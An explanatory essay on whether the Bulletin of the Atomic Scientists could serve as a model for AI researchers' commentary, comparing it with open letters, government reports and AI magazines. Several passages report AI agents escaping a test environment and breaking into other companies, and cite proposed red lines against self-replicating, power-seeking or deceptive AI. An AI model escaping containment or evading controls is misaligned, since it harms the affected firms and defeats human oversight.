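# The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists as a model for expert commentary on AI risk

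## What is the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and how does it work?

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is an American nonprofit organisation that publishes a free website and a bimonthly magazine about human-made dangers, including nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and other disruptive technologies such as artificial intelligence. Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb started it in Chicago in December 1945. Many people know it only through the Doomsday Clock, a clock face on which midnight represents humanity destroying itself. A panel of experts sets the Clock each January, and in January 2026 it chose 85 seconds to midnight, the closest setting so far.

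Many researchers who build or study AI now want to warn the public about their own field, much as the makers of the atomic bomb did. They have mostly used open letters, short signed statements and long reports. The Bulletin, by contrast, is a publication with editors and a schedule, where experts can answer one another and return to a subject a year later. Whether AI researchers could use something like it depends on how it runs, which is less well known than its Doomsday Clock.

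### The founding

The University of Chicago housed part of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb. In late 1945, a few months after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, scientists there formed the Atomic Scientists of Chicago and began to issue a mimeographed newsletter. Eugene Rabinowitch, a biophysicist, founded the newsletter with the physicist Hyman Goldsmith and became its first editor. In March 1946, with the seventh issue, they cut "of Chicago" from the title because the contents and contributors had spread well beyond the city. Albert Einstein and J. Robert Oppenheimer backed the newsletter and wrote for it, but Rabinowitch and Goldsmith edited it. *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the Bulletin's statement on the latest Clock setting, lists Einstein and Oppenheimer first among the founders, though.

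According to the Bulletin's *About us* page, the founders wanted to involve fellow scientists in making national and international policy, and they wanted the public to understand what the bombings meant for humanity. Rabinowitch called educating the public "a long, sustained effort", in a passage that John Mecklin, the Bulletin's editor until 2026, reprinted in *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin* (2025), an interview with the former executive director Kennette Benedict. This helps explain why the scientists wanted a periodical, which is better suited than a petition to teaching people over decades.

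Rabinowitch also thought the bomb would be only the first of many dangerous gifts from modern science, and later editors have cited that remark whenever they widened the magazine's coverage. The magazine ran a cover story on climate change in 1978. In 2007, Benedict formally added climate change and other technologies to the factors considered in setting the Clock. Some board members and the *Chicago Tribune* objected that this would dilute the mission. Benedict defended the change, telling Mecklin that the founders had written about all sorts of technologies from the start. By the same reasoning, AI falls within the original remit.

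The Bulletin has run without a break since 1945 and has kept its title and mission, but its staff, format and much of its subject matter have changed. When Benedict arrived in 2005, she found a magazine that was "all over the map", with articles on human rights and regional conflicts, and she pulled it back towards science and technology. The organisation was also short of money at the time.

### What it publishes now

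Most readers encounter the Bulletin through its free website, which covers four subjects: nuclear risk, climate change, biosecurity and disruptive technologies. The magazine is for subscribers and comes out six times a year. According to the Bulletin's *2025 Annual Report*, 7,500 libraries worldwide carry it. It has been digital since the end of 2008, apart from a printed issue in December 2025 for the eightieth anniversary. The editors build each issue around a theme. In 2025 the themes included nuclear materials, environmental tipping points and pandemics. The November 2026 issue opens with an essay on the Trump administration and the future of climate science.

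The Nuclear Notebook, a regular column begun in May 1987, is very different from commentary. It estimates the size and make-up of the world's nuclear arsenals from public sources, and started as one page of text and one of charts. Mecklin described it to Benedict as "just the facts, ma'am", yet it is among the most consistently popular parts of the publication, and the video versions that a staff member began to make draw 80,000 to 100,000 views each. Opinion pieces about arms control can draw on figures that the Bulletin has gathered for almost forty years.

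The rest of the Bulletin's work is events and the Clock. The staff aimed to hold one webinar a month in 2025 and did so. Each November the Bulletin also holds a fund-raising evening in Chicago, which in 2025 was about AI as an existential risk. The organisation is small, with revenue of about $3.5 million in the 2025 financial year, more than half of it from donors and foundations.

### Three boards

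Until 2008 a single board of directors, descended from the one set up in 1945, oversaw both the Bulletin's finances and its science. Benedict wanted to separate the two because the Bulletin needed fund-raising as well as scientific judgement, and scientists were a less obvious choice for raising money. A vote that year split the board into a Governing Board, which handles finances and communications, and a Science and Security Board, which advises on content and sets the Clock. Benedict says in the interview that the change helped the finances enormously and deepened the Bulletin's scientific authority. She designed it, so she is not a neutral judge, but the split makes sense because people whom the Bulletin recruits for their wealth or business experience do not have to pronounce on nuclear strategy.

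The Bulletin's *Science and Security Board* page lists the board's duties beyond the yearly Clock decision, which include serving as the editorial advisory board, speaking to the press, finding new experts to write, and keeping the Governing Board and the chief executive informed about emerging risks. Mecklin told Salon that the board has about 18 members (*Risk of nuclear catastrophe is worse than ever. We can change that*). The two newest are Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in nuclear proliferation, and Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on cyber policy. *What's new at the Bulletin* lists their appointments among its 2026 announcements. Board members also write articles. When the Fukushima nuclear accident happened in 2011, the Bulletin had one editor and perhaps two part-time helpers, and Benedict recruited nearly half of the board to write.

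A third body, the Board of Sponsors, mostly lends the Bulletin prestige. The Science and Security Board consults it before setting the Clock. The sponsors included eight Nobel laureates in January 2026, down from fourteen in 2018. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees were both sponsors in 2007, when Rees hosted the London half of a transatlantic Clock announcement that CNN carried live.

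The division between money and content is not complete. The chair of the Science and Security Board automatically has a seat on the Governing Board. The Science and Security Board also proposes authors and comments on coverage, which gives it some influence over what is published, even if the editor makes the decisions. Strict editorial independence means freedom from a publication's own board as well as from donors, employers and governments, so it depends on whether the board's advice ever becomes an instruction. The board's listed duties are to advise and to set the Clock, and they include no power to approve or stop an article.

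### From pitch to publication

An article may begin with a call from an editor or an offer from an expert. Mecklin told Benedict that almost any major scientist would take a call from the Bulletin, which he thought unimaginable for most journalists, and that experts often came forward with their own ideas. In 2025, the masthead on the Bulletin's *Do you have a news tip?* page listed an editor for each of its four beats, including Sara Goudarzi for AI and disruptive technologies.

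Uninvited writers send a pitch and a professional biography so that the editors can judge whether the writer is suited to the piece. On the website, opinion articles run from 800 to 1,300 words and analyses from 1,000 to 3,000. Magazine articles are generally 2,000 to 4,000 words. The editors do not want research papers. The Bulletin has no formal peer review, although it is sometimes taken for an academic journal and citation indexes list it as one. Editors send unsolicited articles to outside colleagues for an opinion, and they expect authors to document their claims with links on the web and footnotes in the magazine.

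Editors then revise the articles, apparently heavily. An older job advertisement for an *Assistant Editor* describes working closely with leading scientists to make their articles accessible to policymakers and lay readers. It requires at least three years in journalism but lists experience of editing in the Bulletin's fields only as an advantage, so the Bulletin relies on its authors for expertise and on its editors to make the articles readable to outsiders. Benedict considers making expert knowledge accessible the Bulletin's major mission. She had spent almost twenty years at the MacArthur Foundation, a large American grant-maker, funding research that she then saw "locked up in universities".

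*The Bulletin's publishing contract and terms* (2023) allows the editors to revise, abridge and adapt a text as they think fit, and does not oblige them to publish it. They may check its accuracy, but the author remains responsible for it. The author keeps the copyright and agrees not to publish the piece elsewhere for six months. The contract does not show how often the editors use these powers, but its terms are unlike those of a platform where experts post what they like.

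Two clauses in the Bulletin's contract with authors would matter a good deal to AI researchers. One requires authors to declare that they have no financial or business relationship that conflicts with the article, and that they hold no stock in the companies they write about or in those companies' competitors. The other requires them to declare that no confidentiality agreement restricts what they publish. An engineer with shares in a frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable AI models) could not truthfully sign the first declaration for an article about that lab or its rivals. Perhaps the editors would amend the wording and disclose the interest to readers instead, since the same clause asks authors to report potential conflicts before publication. The contract also forbids authors to reveal non-public information about the Bulletin's own editing if it is confidential or "disparaging".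 This restriction is similar to, but narrower than, the non-disparagement agreements that some companies ask departing staff to sign.

Students and recent graduates can write for a separate feature, Voices of Tomorrow. According to an older Bulletin description, they finish their pieces under the direction of experienced editors. The best contribution of the year wins the Leonard M. Rieser Award. The 2025 winner was Ethan Beaty's article on how AI-generated misinformation hampers emergency services. In August 2026 the Bulletin also advertised for editorial fellows in biosecurity and AI. The editor-in-chief chooses the fellows after consulting the chief executive and staff (Mecklin, 2026, *Apply to be a 2026 Bulletin Editorial Fellow*).

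Staff editors write for the Bulletin alongside outside experts. The Bulletin also works like a newspaper in inviting anonymous tips through the encrypted messaging service Signal, asking for "specific facts and evidence, not opinion". This approach fits Mecklin's background. While Rabinowitch was a working scientist, Mecklin had been an investigative reporter at the *Houston Post* and then the top editor of two magazines, according to *John Mecklin to succeed Mindy Kay Bricker as Editor of the Bulletin*. Mecklin joined the Bulletin in 2011, became editor-in-chief in 2014 and retired in 2026.

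His successor, Sharon Weinberger, was national security editor of the *Wall Street Journal* from 2022 to 2026 and has written books on the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and on nuclear weapons sites, according to the publisher Hachette's page *Sharon Weinberger*. Her interview with the Columbia Journalism Review, *I'm an optimist at heart*, is about how journalism can help rein in the "techno-military-industrial complex", which sounds more like a reporter's agenda than a scientist's. The phrase "a magazine by scientists" can therefore mislead, because scientists and other specialists write much of the Bulletin and advise it, but professional journalists decide what goes in.

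The Bulletin lets contributors disagree, within limits. *American scientists as public citizens* (2015), by the historians David Kaiser and Benjamin Wilson, describes it as a discussion forum and a sounding board for the big arguments of the nuclear age, from atomic espionage to missile defence. The article appeared in the Bulletin itself, for its seventieth anniversary, but the list of past contributors supports this description. It includes Edward Teller, the leading champion of the hydrogen bomb, Leo Szilard, who campaigned for arms control, and several Soviet scientists. Yet the *About us* page contains the sentence "We are not a debating society" and a declaration that the Bulletin has one prejudice, against extinction. Contributors can disagree about whether missile defence makes war more likely, but a writer who thinks the whole worry about man-made catastrophe is overblown would be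 arguing against the reason the publication exists.

### Who reads it

The website has more than 500,000 readers a month according to the annual report, and roughly 600,000 according to Mecklin in December 2025. Both numbers come from the Bulletin, and they may differ only because the first is a cautious minimum and the second a recent average. Mecklin estimates that the audience is 15 or 20 times as large as when he arrived, which would put the earlier figure at 30,000 to 40,000. About half of the readers live outside the United States.

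They are also young. Mecklin said about 50 per cent were under 35 and 70 per cent under 45, but the age chart in the annual report adds up to 45.7 per cent and 62.1 per cent. Benedict and Mecklin both credit the Bulletin's move from print to the web, which a lack of money had partly forced.

Much of this attention comes in bursts that monthly averages don't show. In June 2025, when Israel and then the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites, an article by the Iran specialist Richard Nephew on the Fordow enrichment plant drew about 431,000 page views. Another article on Iran, by Ed Lyman, also made the year's most-read list, with 74,000. Only 16,500 of the users who opened Nephew's article were returning visitors. So most readers came because of the crisis and found an expert's explanation already edited and online, which only an institution that existed before the crisis could provide.

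### The features worth testing

AI researchers could borrow five features of the Bulletin, and a new venue could adopt some of them without the others.

- Scientist authorship: people with first-hand knowledge of a technology explain its dangers under their own names, with a journalist's help. In AI, many of those people work for the companies concerned.
- Editorial independence, which covers the choice of what to print as well as the source of the money.
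- Continuity. The Bulletin has kept one title and one mission for eighty-one years, and the Nuclear Notebook has kept up one set of estimates since 1987.
- Open disagreement in print, so that a reader can watch specialists answer one another. The limits here are those of a publication with a cause.
- A public symbol. Mecklin says that people at parties look blank when he names the Bulletin and brighten when he mentions the Clock.

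## What can open letters and short statements by AI experts do, and what can they not?

An open letter makes a demand or an argument, carries many signatures and usually appears once. An expert statement is shorter and records only what the signatories agree on, without their reasons. Both are quicker and cheaper to produce than a publication like the Bulletin, which has to hire editors and fill a new issue every two months.

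### The two texts of 2023

The best-known open letter on AI is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said it did not want to halt AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market.

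More than 1,100 people had signed the open letter by 29 March, according to Fortune (2023), and the total eventually reached tens of thousands. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the eminent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The early checks on signatures were poor. Yann LeCun's name appeared on the list, and LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had to announce that he had not signed.

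Many of those who really had signed did so for reasons other than the letter's. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec asked early signatories about their motives. Relatively few saw AI as a looming threat to humanity itself, and a good many were mainly worried about how fast companies were competing. According to the institute's FAQ, its staff wrote the answers there, which do not necessarily reflect the signatories' views. A journalist could therefore ask the organiser what the letter meant, but the signatories had never agreed on an answer.

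Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a much shorter statement. Its *Statement on AI Risk* says in a single sentence of 22 words that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no reasons and proposes no policy. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. In the preamble, the Center explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it hoped to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. Common knowledge is a term from game theory for something that everyone knows and that everyone knows the others know. People can raise a concern that has this status without looking like cranks.

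The Center checked signatories by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the statement. None of them had signed the pause letter.

### From a ban to an option

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a 30-word statement. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human minds, until the public strongly supports the work and there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and keep control. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) lists Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon among the signatories. The statement soon had more than 50,000 signatures, and the Center for AI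 Safety said in its newsletter that the group was the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. It included five Nobel laureates. Anyone could sign through the main website or the campaign platform Eko. The forum user plex remarked in *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) that Eko seemed to do less checking, although its signatures counted towards the total.

The letters of 2026 came mostly from inside the industry, and several appeared within days of one another. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies. A letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appeared three days later. Microsoft organised it and 235 companies signed it, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recounts in *Open letters about AI development*. The signatories argued that relying on a few closed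 models is not inherently safe, because such models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Anthropic did not sign and published its own position.

Then on 28 July more than a thousand employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had organised, according to Notebookcheck. In about 160 words, the signatories warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that progress, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on launch day that both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the letter. OpenAI later signed the open-weights letter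 as well. The two letters do not flatly contradict each other, but it is hard to see how anyone would pace a frontier that includes models anyone can copy, and signatories of an open letter do not have to explain how.

A copy of *Pacing the Frontier* that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day lists 1,134 signatories, 867 by name and 267 anonymously. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The Moroccan news site Le360, in *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026), counted 1,273 "verified" signatories two days later, and Willison gives 1,324 for 2 August. Readers have to take the organisers' word for the anonymous signatories, but anonymity is useful here because an employee's contract or manager may discourage a public warning.

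Nearly half the signatories came from Anthropic. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces Andrew Trask's estimate that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, against 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google, including DeepMind. These figures are rough because Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn. They are still a useful check on headlines about what "AI workers" want, since even at Anthropic about nine in ten had not signed. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate than staff overall.

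### What a short text gains and loses

A short text is easier to sign because it contains less to object to, but for the same reason it is less informative. Length is only a rough guide to whether people will sign. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that leaders of AI labs, and even LeCun, who is sceptical of existential risk, agreed to the 2017 Asilomar Principles, a list of 23 mostly mild guidelines. The superintelligence statement is far shorter, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign it, presumably because they would have been asking governments to ban what their companies were trying to build. How hard a text is to sign therefore depends mainly on how much it commits signatories to, and each added clause may commit them to more.

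Even a very short demand can leave its most important term undefined, as the superintelligence statement does with "broad scientific consensus". In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), one signatory's personal threshold is a risk of everyone dying that is far lower than today's, though not zero. Other signatories may want something close to proof, or may care more about the public's consent than about agreement among scientists.

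Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks *Pacing the Frontier* says about as much as it could while still getting as many signatures as it did. It asks for preparation rather than intervention, uses "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause" or "shutdown", and does not spell out the worst outcomes. People could sign it without holding any particular view about human extinction.

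Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, went through the letter clause by clause and called its wording "softpedaling". His best example is the phrase "address emerging risks". An outsider may take it to mean fixing models that sometimes break out of their test environments, while a signatory may mean preventing AI from displacing humanity. Soares would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz also prefers that version but thinks the word "stop" would have lost many signatories. They seem to agree about the facts but disagree about whether keeping those signatories justified the vaguer wording. It was justified if the letter's main purpose was to reveal how many insiders were worried, but if policymakers were meant to act on the letter,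 someone still needs to tell them which risk the signatories had in mind.

The organisers let signatories add comments, and 70 of the first 1,134 did. These comments are the most informative part of the exercise. Danny Sawyer, a scientist at Google, thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good without proper care, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, thinks there is "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, does not consider the current pace dangerous yet. Their colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell calls the attempt to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "insane and suicidal". At OpenAI, Micah Carroll can imagine an urgent need for an indefinite ban, and Dylan Moore wants the United States to keep its lead.

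Sawyer and Bennett disagree enough that an argument between them could be useful, but each wrote a paragraph on the signature page and neither replied to the other. An editor at a standing venue, one that publishes regularly and where arguments can be answered, could have asked each for a thousand words and printed the replies.

The letter did create common knowledge among competitors, and several signatories gave this as their reason for signing. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at the various labs, in China as well as the US, see that the others also think they need to slow down. A signed list suits this purpose because readers can easily count the names. This one also gave the signatories' employers, so nobody could attribute the concern to one company's culture. A magazine article by a single researcher could not have shown that people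 across competing labs shared the concern.

### Advertising, distraction and the lack of follow-up

When executives sign a warning about their own technology, critics suspect them of advertising it. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown, days after it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) mentions the long-standing charge that the company practises "doom marketing", presenting its products as so good that they are dangerous.

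Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, drew the opposite lesson from the July letter, telling Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that agreement between such bitter rivals was a warning worth attention. Most of the signatories were also not executives. This only partly answers the concern about self-interest, since ordinary employees often hold shares in their company, and the Bulletin's contract would require them to declare that they had none. A better reply is that self-interest does not make a warning false. President Trump, who has called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy", was instead puzzled and asked why industry leaders would request rules that could bankrupt them.

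OpenAI's influence over the wording is harder to excuse. Altman told reporters that the company had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's agents had just broken into other firms, and its own employees were using the petition to ask for oversight. Soares assumed that communications teams had fought over the phrasing. Readers cannot tell which sentences the employees would have written on their own.

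Another objection is that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing. The pause letter cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and the paper's other listed authors responded within days that the letter focused on imagined future minds while companies were already exploiting workers and spreading bias. Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, answered in its press release that society has to deal with misuse and misinformation and also prepare for worse. Some of the July signatories share that view. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic, for example, listed labour markets, democratic institutions and the environment among her reasons for signing.

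Hendrycks's answer works for people, who can care about both, but it is less convincing for a 22-word statement, where anything left out looks unimportant. Researchers have since used survey experiments to test whether such warnings distract the public. An outlet that publishes all year can run an article on biased software in one issue and one on loss of control in the next.

People usually cite the pause letter as evidence that nobody follows up on open letters. Nicholas Felstead (2026) writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that it attracted tens of thousands of signatures and "changed nothing", because no lab could be confident that the others would stop too. Each lab would be better off if all of them slowed down, but any lab that slowed alone would lose its place to a less careful rival. More signatures could not have solved this problem. Signing also didn't commit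 people to much. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months after calling for the pause.

*Pacing the Frontier* apparently reflects this lesson. It addressed a government, which could in principle bind every company at once, and asked for tools rather than restraint. The lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety followed on 4 September with a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), calling on the labs to agree on a pacing framework. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. It is impossible to say how much of this was due to *Pacing the Frontier*, since the July break-in had alarmed the same people.

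Two readers who commented under Mowshowitz's post disagreed about what such letters can achieve. One thought employees' letters succeed when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return as chief executive in 2023, and expected little from an appeal to Washington. The other, who occasionally speaks to policymakers, replied that officials know they can't judge the technical questions themselves, so a credible public signal helps them justify acting. Both could be right, because a signal can help justify action without specifying which action to take. Tim Fist, whom Mowshowitz also cites, noted that the letter doesn't specify what an intervention would look like or offer lawmakers conclusive evidence of the danger. Someone has to supply both later, and the 1,324 signatories have no editor, budget or regular publication for doing so.

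### The antitrust lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's company, in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would leave subscribers with less for their money. According to the Associated Press reporter Kaitlyn Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the evidence consists largely of public statements. Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis each responded in agreement the same day. The plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination to the July letter and quote its phrase about competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" development.

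Felstead had explained the underlying law in June, before the suit. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds outright, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. A joint pause in releasing products could well count as one. Safety may be no defence. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in a case about engineers who had banned competitive bidding on the ground that it endangered the public. A company that decides on its own to pause runs little risk, because there is no agreement. The features that would make a joint pause work, such as firm commitments and mutual checks, would also prove that an agreement existed.

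The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. American courts have held since the 1960s that competitors may generally lobby the government together without breaking antitrust law, so the July letter, a request to the US government, is much safer than a promise between chief executives. A text like the 2023 extinction statement, which commits nobody to anything, should be safer still. But the plaintiffs used the July letter as background to their case even though it is a petition. Antitrust cases can take years and a losing defendant pays three times the damages, so that use alone may lead a cautious company lawyer to advise an executive against signing the next letter.

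Washington seems unlikely to remove the antitrust risk soon. Amodei had asked in the essay for "a narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, while Altman saw no need to wait for one. The Republican senator Josh Hawley ruled out any exemption for such powerful companies. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Critics of corporate power also oppose an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose another structure for safety talks. In November, specialists writing in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether the law already allows such cooperation or whether regulators should first clarify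 it.

The case matters for magazines as well as for letters. Amodei's essay had one author, but on the plaintiffs' account it came to look like an agreement because rivals publicly said yes to it. If the heads of competing labs debated the pace of development in a journal, and one wrote that the company would slow down if the others did, their lawyers would worry that this exchange could look like an agreement too. Researchers who don't control release schedules have much less to worry about, because they can argue in print about how fast AI should advance without offering anything a competitor could accept.

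## Which reports and publications already give AI researchers a standing venue?

AI researchers already have several places to publish. Scientific panels review the evidence on AI risk for governments, and a few young magazines edit articles by specialists for general readers. Newsletters and forums publish faster, most without an outside editor. Each fills part of the Bulletin's role, but they differ considerably in who decides what appears and whether anyone has to answer objections.

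### Reports for governments

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing AI has to an official review of the science. Governments asked for it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the first edition appeared in January 2025. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, who also signed the 2023 pause letter. The British government commissioned the report and houses its secretariat in the UK AI Security Institute, a state research body, according to a press release from Bengio's office, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

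*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition, drew on more than 100 experts, just over 30 of whom wrote it. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominated an advisory panel. China is among those countries but the United States is not, although most of the frontier labs are American. The panel still had 30 countries in November 2025, according to *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025).

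The writers send early drafts to outside specialists. A combined draft then goes to the panel, a group of senior advisers, and reviewers from civil society and industry. In 2026 the industry reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers decide which comments to accept. A government's nominee can object to a sentence but can't veto it, whereas governments approve the UN climate panel's main summaries line by line.

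This freedom comes with two restrictions. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, and according to its disclaimer it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government that supported it. The writers record disagreement in the text rather than in signed dissents, usually by contrasting what "some" experts believe with what "others" believe and citing published work.

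Readers therefore can't see how much the contributors disagree. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who warns that people may be unable to control superintelligent AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who expects AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Both saw the draft, but the finished text doesn't show what either would have changed.

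A yearly report also dates quickly. Bengio and the two lead writers acknowledged this in an opinion piece, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, which introduced shorter interim updates. The first appeared on 15 October 2025 and covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *First key update* (2025). The second followed on 25 November and covered safeguards and risk management. The opinion piece ran in Transformer, a specialist magazine, so even they used an edited outlet to make an argument in their own names.

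The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so it doesn't include the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) still cited it in September for the finding that "today's systems" can't cause humanity to lose control, but had to add that agents had recently been acting on their own in ways that resembled that scenario.

The second edition is also narrower than the first. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly because the UN now has its own panel on such matters. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). Rudaw reported that the panel has 40 members from all five UN regions. Its seven subjects range from the economy to human rights and child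 safety.

In September the UN panel also commented on a single event, the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. It pointed to weak network isolation, poor handling of credentials and inadequate monitoring, according to IBTimes UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026). That is closer to what a periodical does, though it came two months after the news. But Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the journalist Maria Ressa, so the two bodies are not fully independent when they agree.

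A third report, Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), serves researchers more than the public. It is essentially a list of technical work that its contributors want done, including better ways to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

### Statements by Chinese and Western scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are small meetings where senior scientists, many of them from China and the West, talk for a few days and then publish a joint statement. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists four meetings: Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won computer science's highest prize, the Turing Award, signed the first three statements. Hinton signed the Beijing and Venice statements, according to the *International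 Dialogues on AI Safety* page of the research group FAR.AI.

These scientists go further than the International AI Safety Report because they are free to make recommendations. In Beijing they proposed red lines, including a ban on developing AI that can copy or improve itself without human involvement, seek power or deceive its creators. Under the enforcement plan they proposed in Venice, developers would have to show their national authorities that a system will not cross the red lines, and countries could refuse market access to anyone who broke the common standards. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduced the proposals for general readers. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the signatories also asked governments to prepare for emergencies and to fund research into ways of checking developers' safety claims.

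This is more specific than *Pacing the Frontier*, and agreement between Chinese and American scientists is hard to get otherwise. But readers see only the wording that everyone present could accept. During the Cold War, the Bulletin printed Soviet scientists under their own names, so American readers could follow arguments they might reject. The Dialogues have no regular outlet like that between meetings.

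### Edited magazines

AI Frontiers comes closest to the Bulletin in form. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement, launched it in April 2025 as a forum for expert commentary. AI Frontiers' *Publish an Article* argues that useful debate about AI is scattered across platforms and confined to separate disciplines, and that experts should not have to spend years building a social media following to be heard. New articles appear weekly. The editors choose submissions for important ideas and accessible writing, and they advise authors to explain their idea aloud to someone from another field before writing it down.

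AI Frontiers' *Dan Hendrycks* discloses that the Center for AI Safety funds the magazine and that the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, is its editor-in-chief. Hendrycks also writes for it often. One of his articles criticizes mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand AI models by studying their internal workings, and another replies to critics of his proposal that countries deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. The magazine prints outsiders who disagree with common fears about AI, as the example below shows, but a critic of the Center has to submit the article to a publication that the Center's director edits.

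Transformer, published by the nonprofit Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, is more of a news magazine about AI policy, and it works very differently from the Bulletin. In its guide for freelancers, Transformer asks them to name the people they would interview and include examples of previous journalism, and it pays more for original reporting than for analysis of published material. These terms suit a reporter better than a researcher with an argument. Researchers can still publish in its opinion pages, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl did.

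Asterisk, a quarterly with grants from the foundation Open Philanthropy, covers AI among many other subjects and gives writers more room. It has also published exchanges between people who disagree, which most AI outlets rarely do. In 2023 it printed a written debate between the economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu on whether AI could cause explosive economic growth. Two years later it published a joint article by Narayanan, his co-author Sayash Kapoor and several forecasters who expect superintelligence soon, in which the two camps set out what they agreed on. A policymaker could learn more from either exchange than from a list of signatures. But a quarterly that covers so many subjects can't follow every dispute about AI.

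### Newsletters

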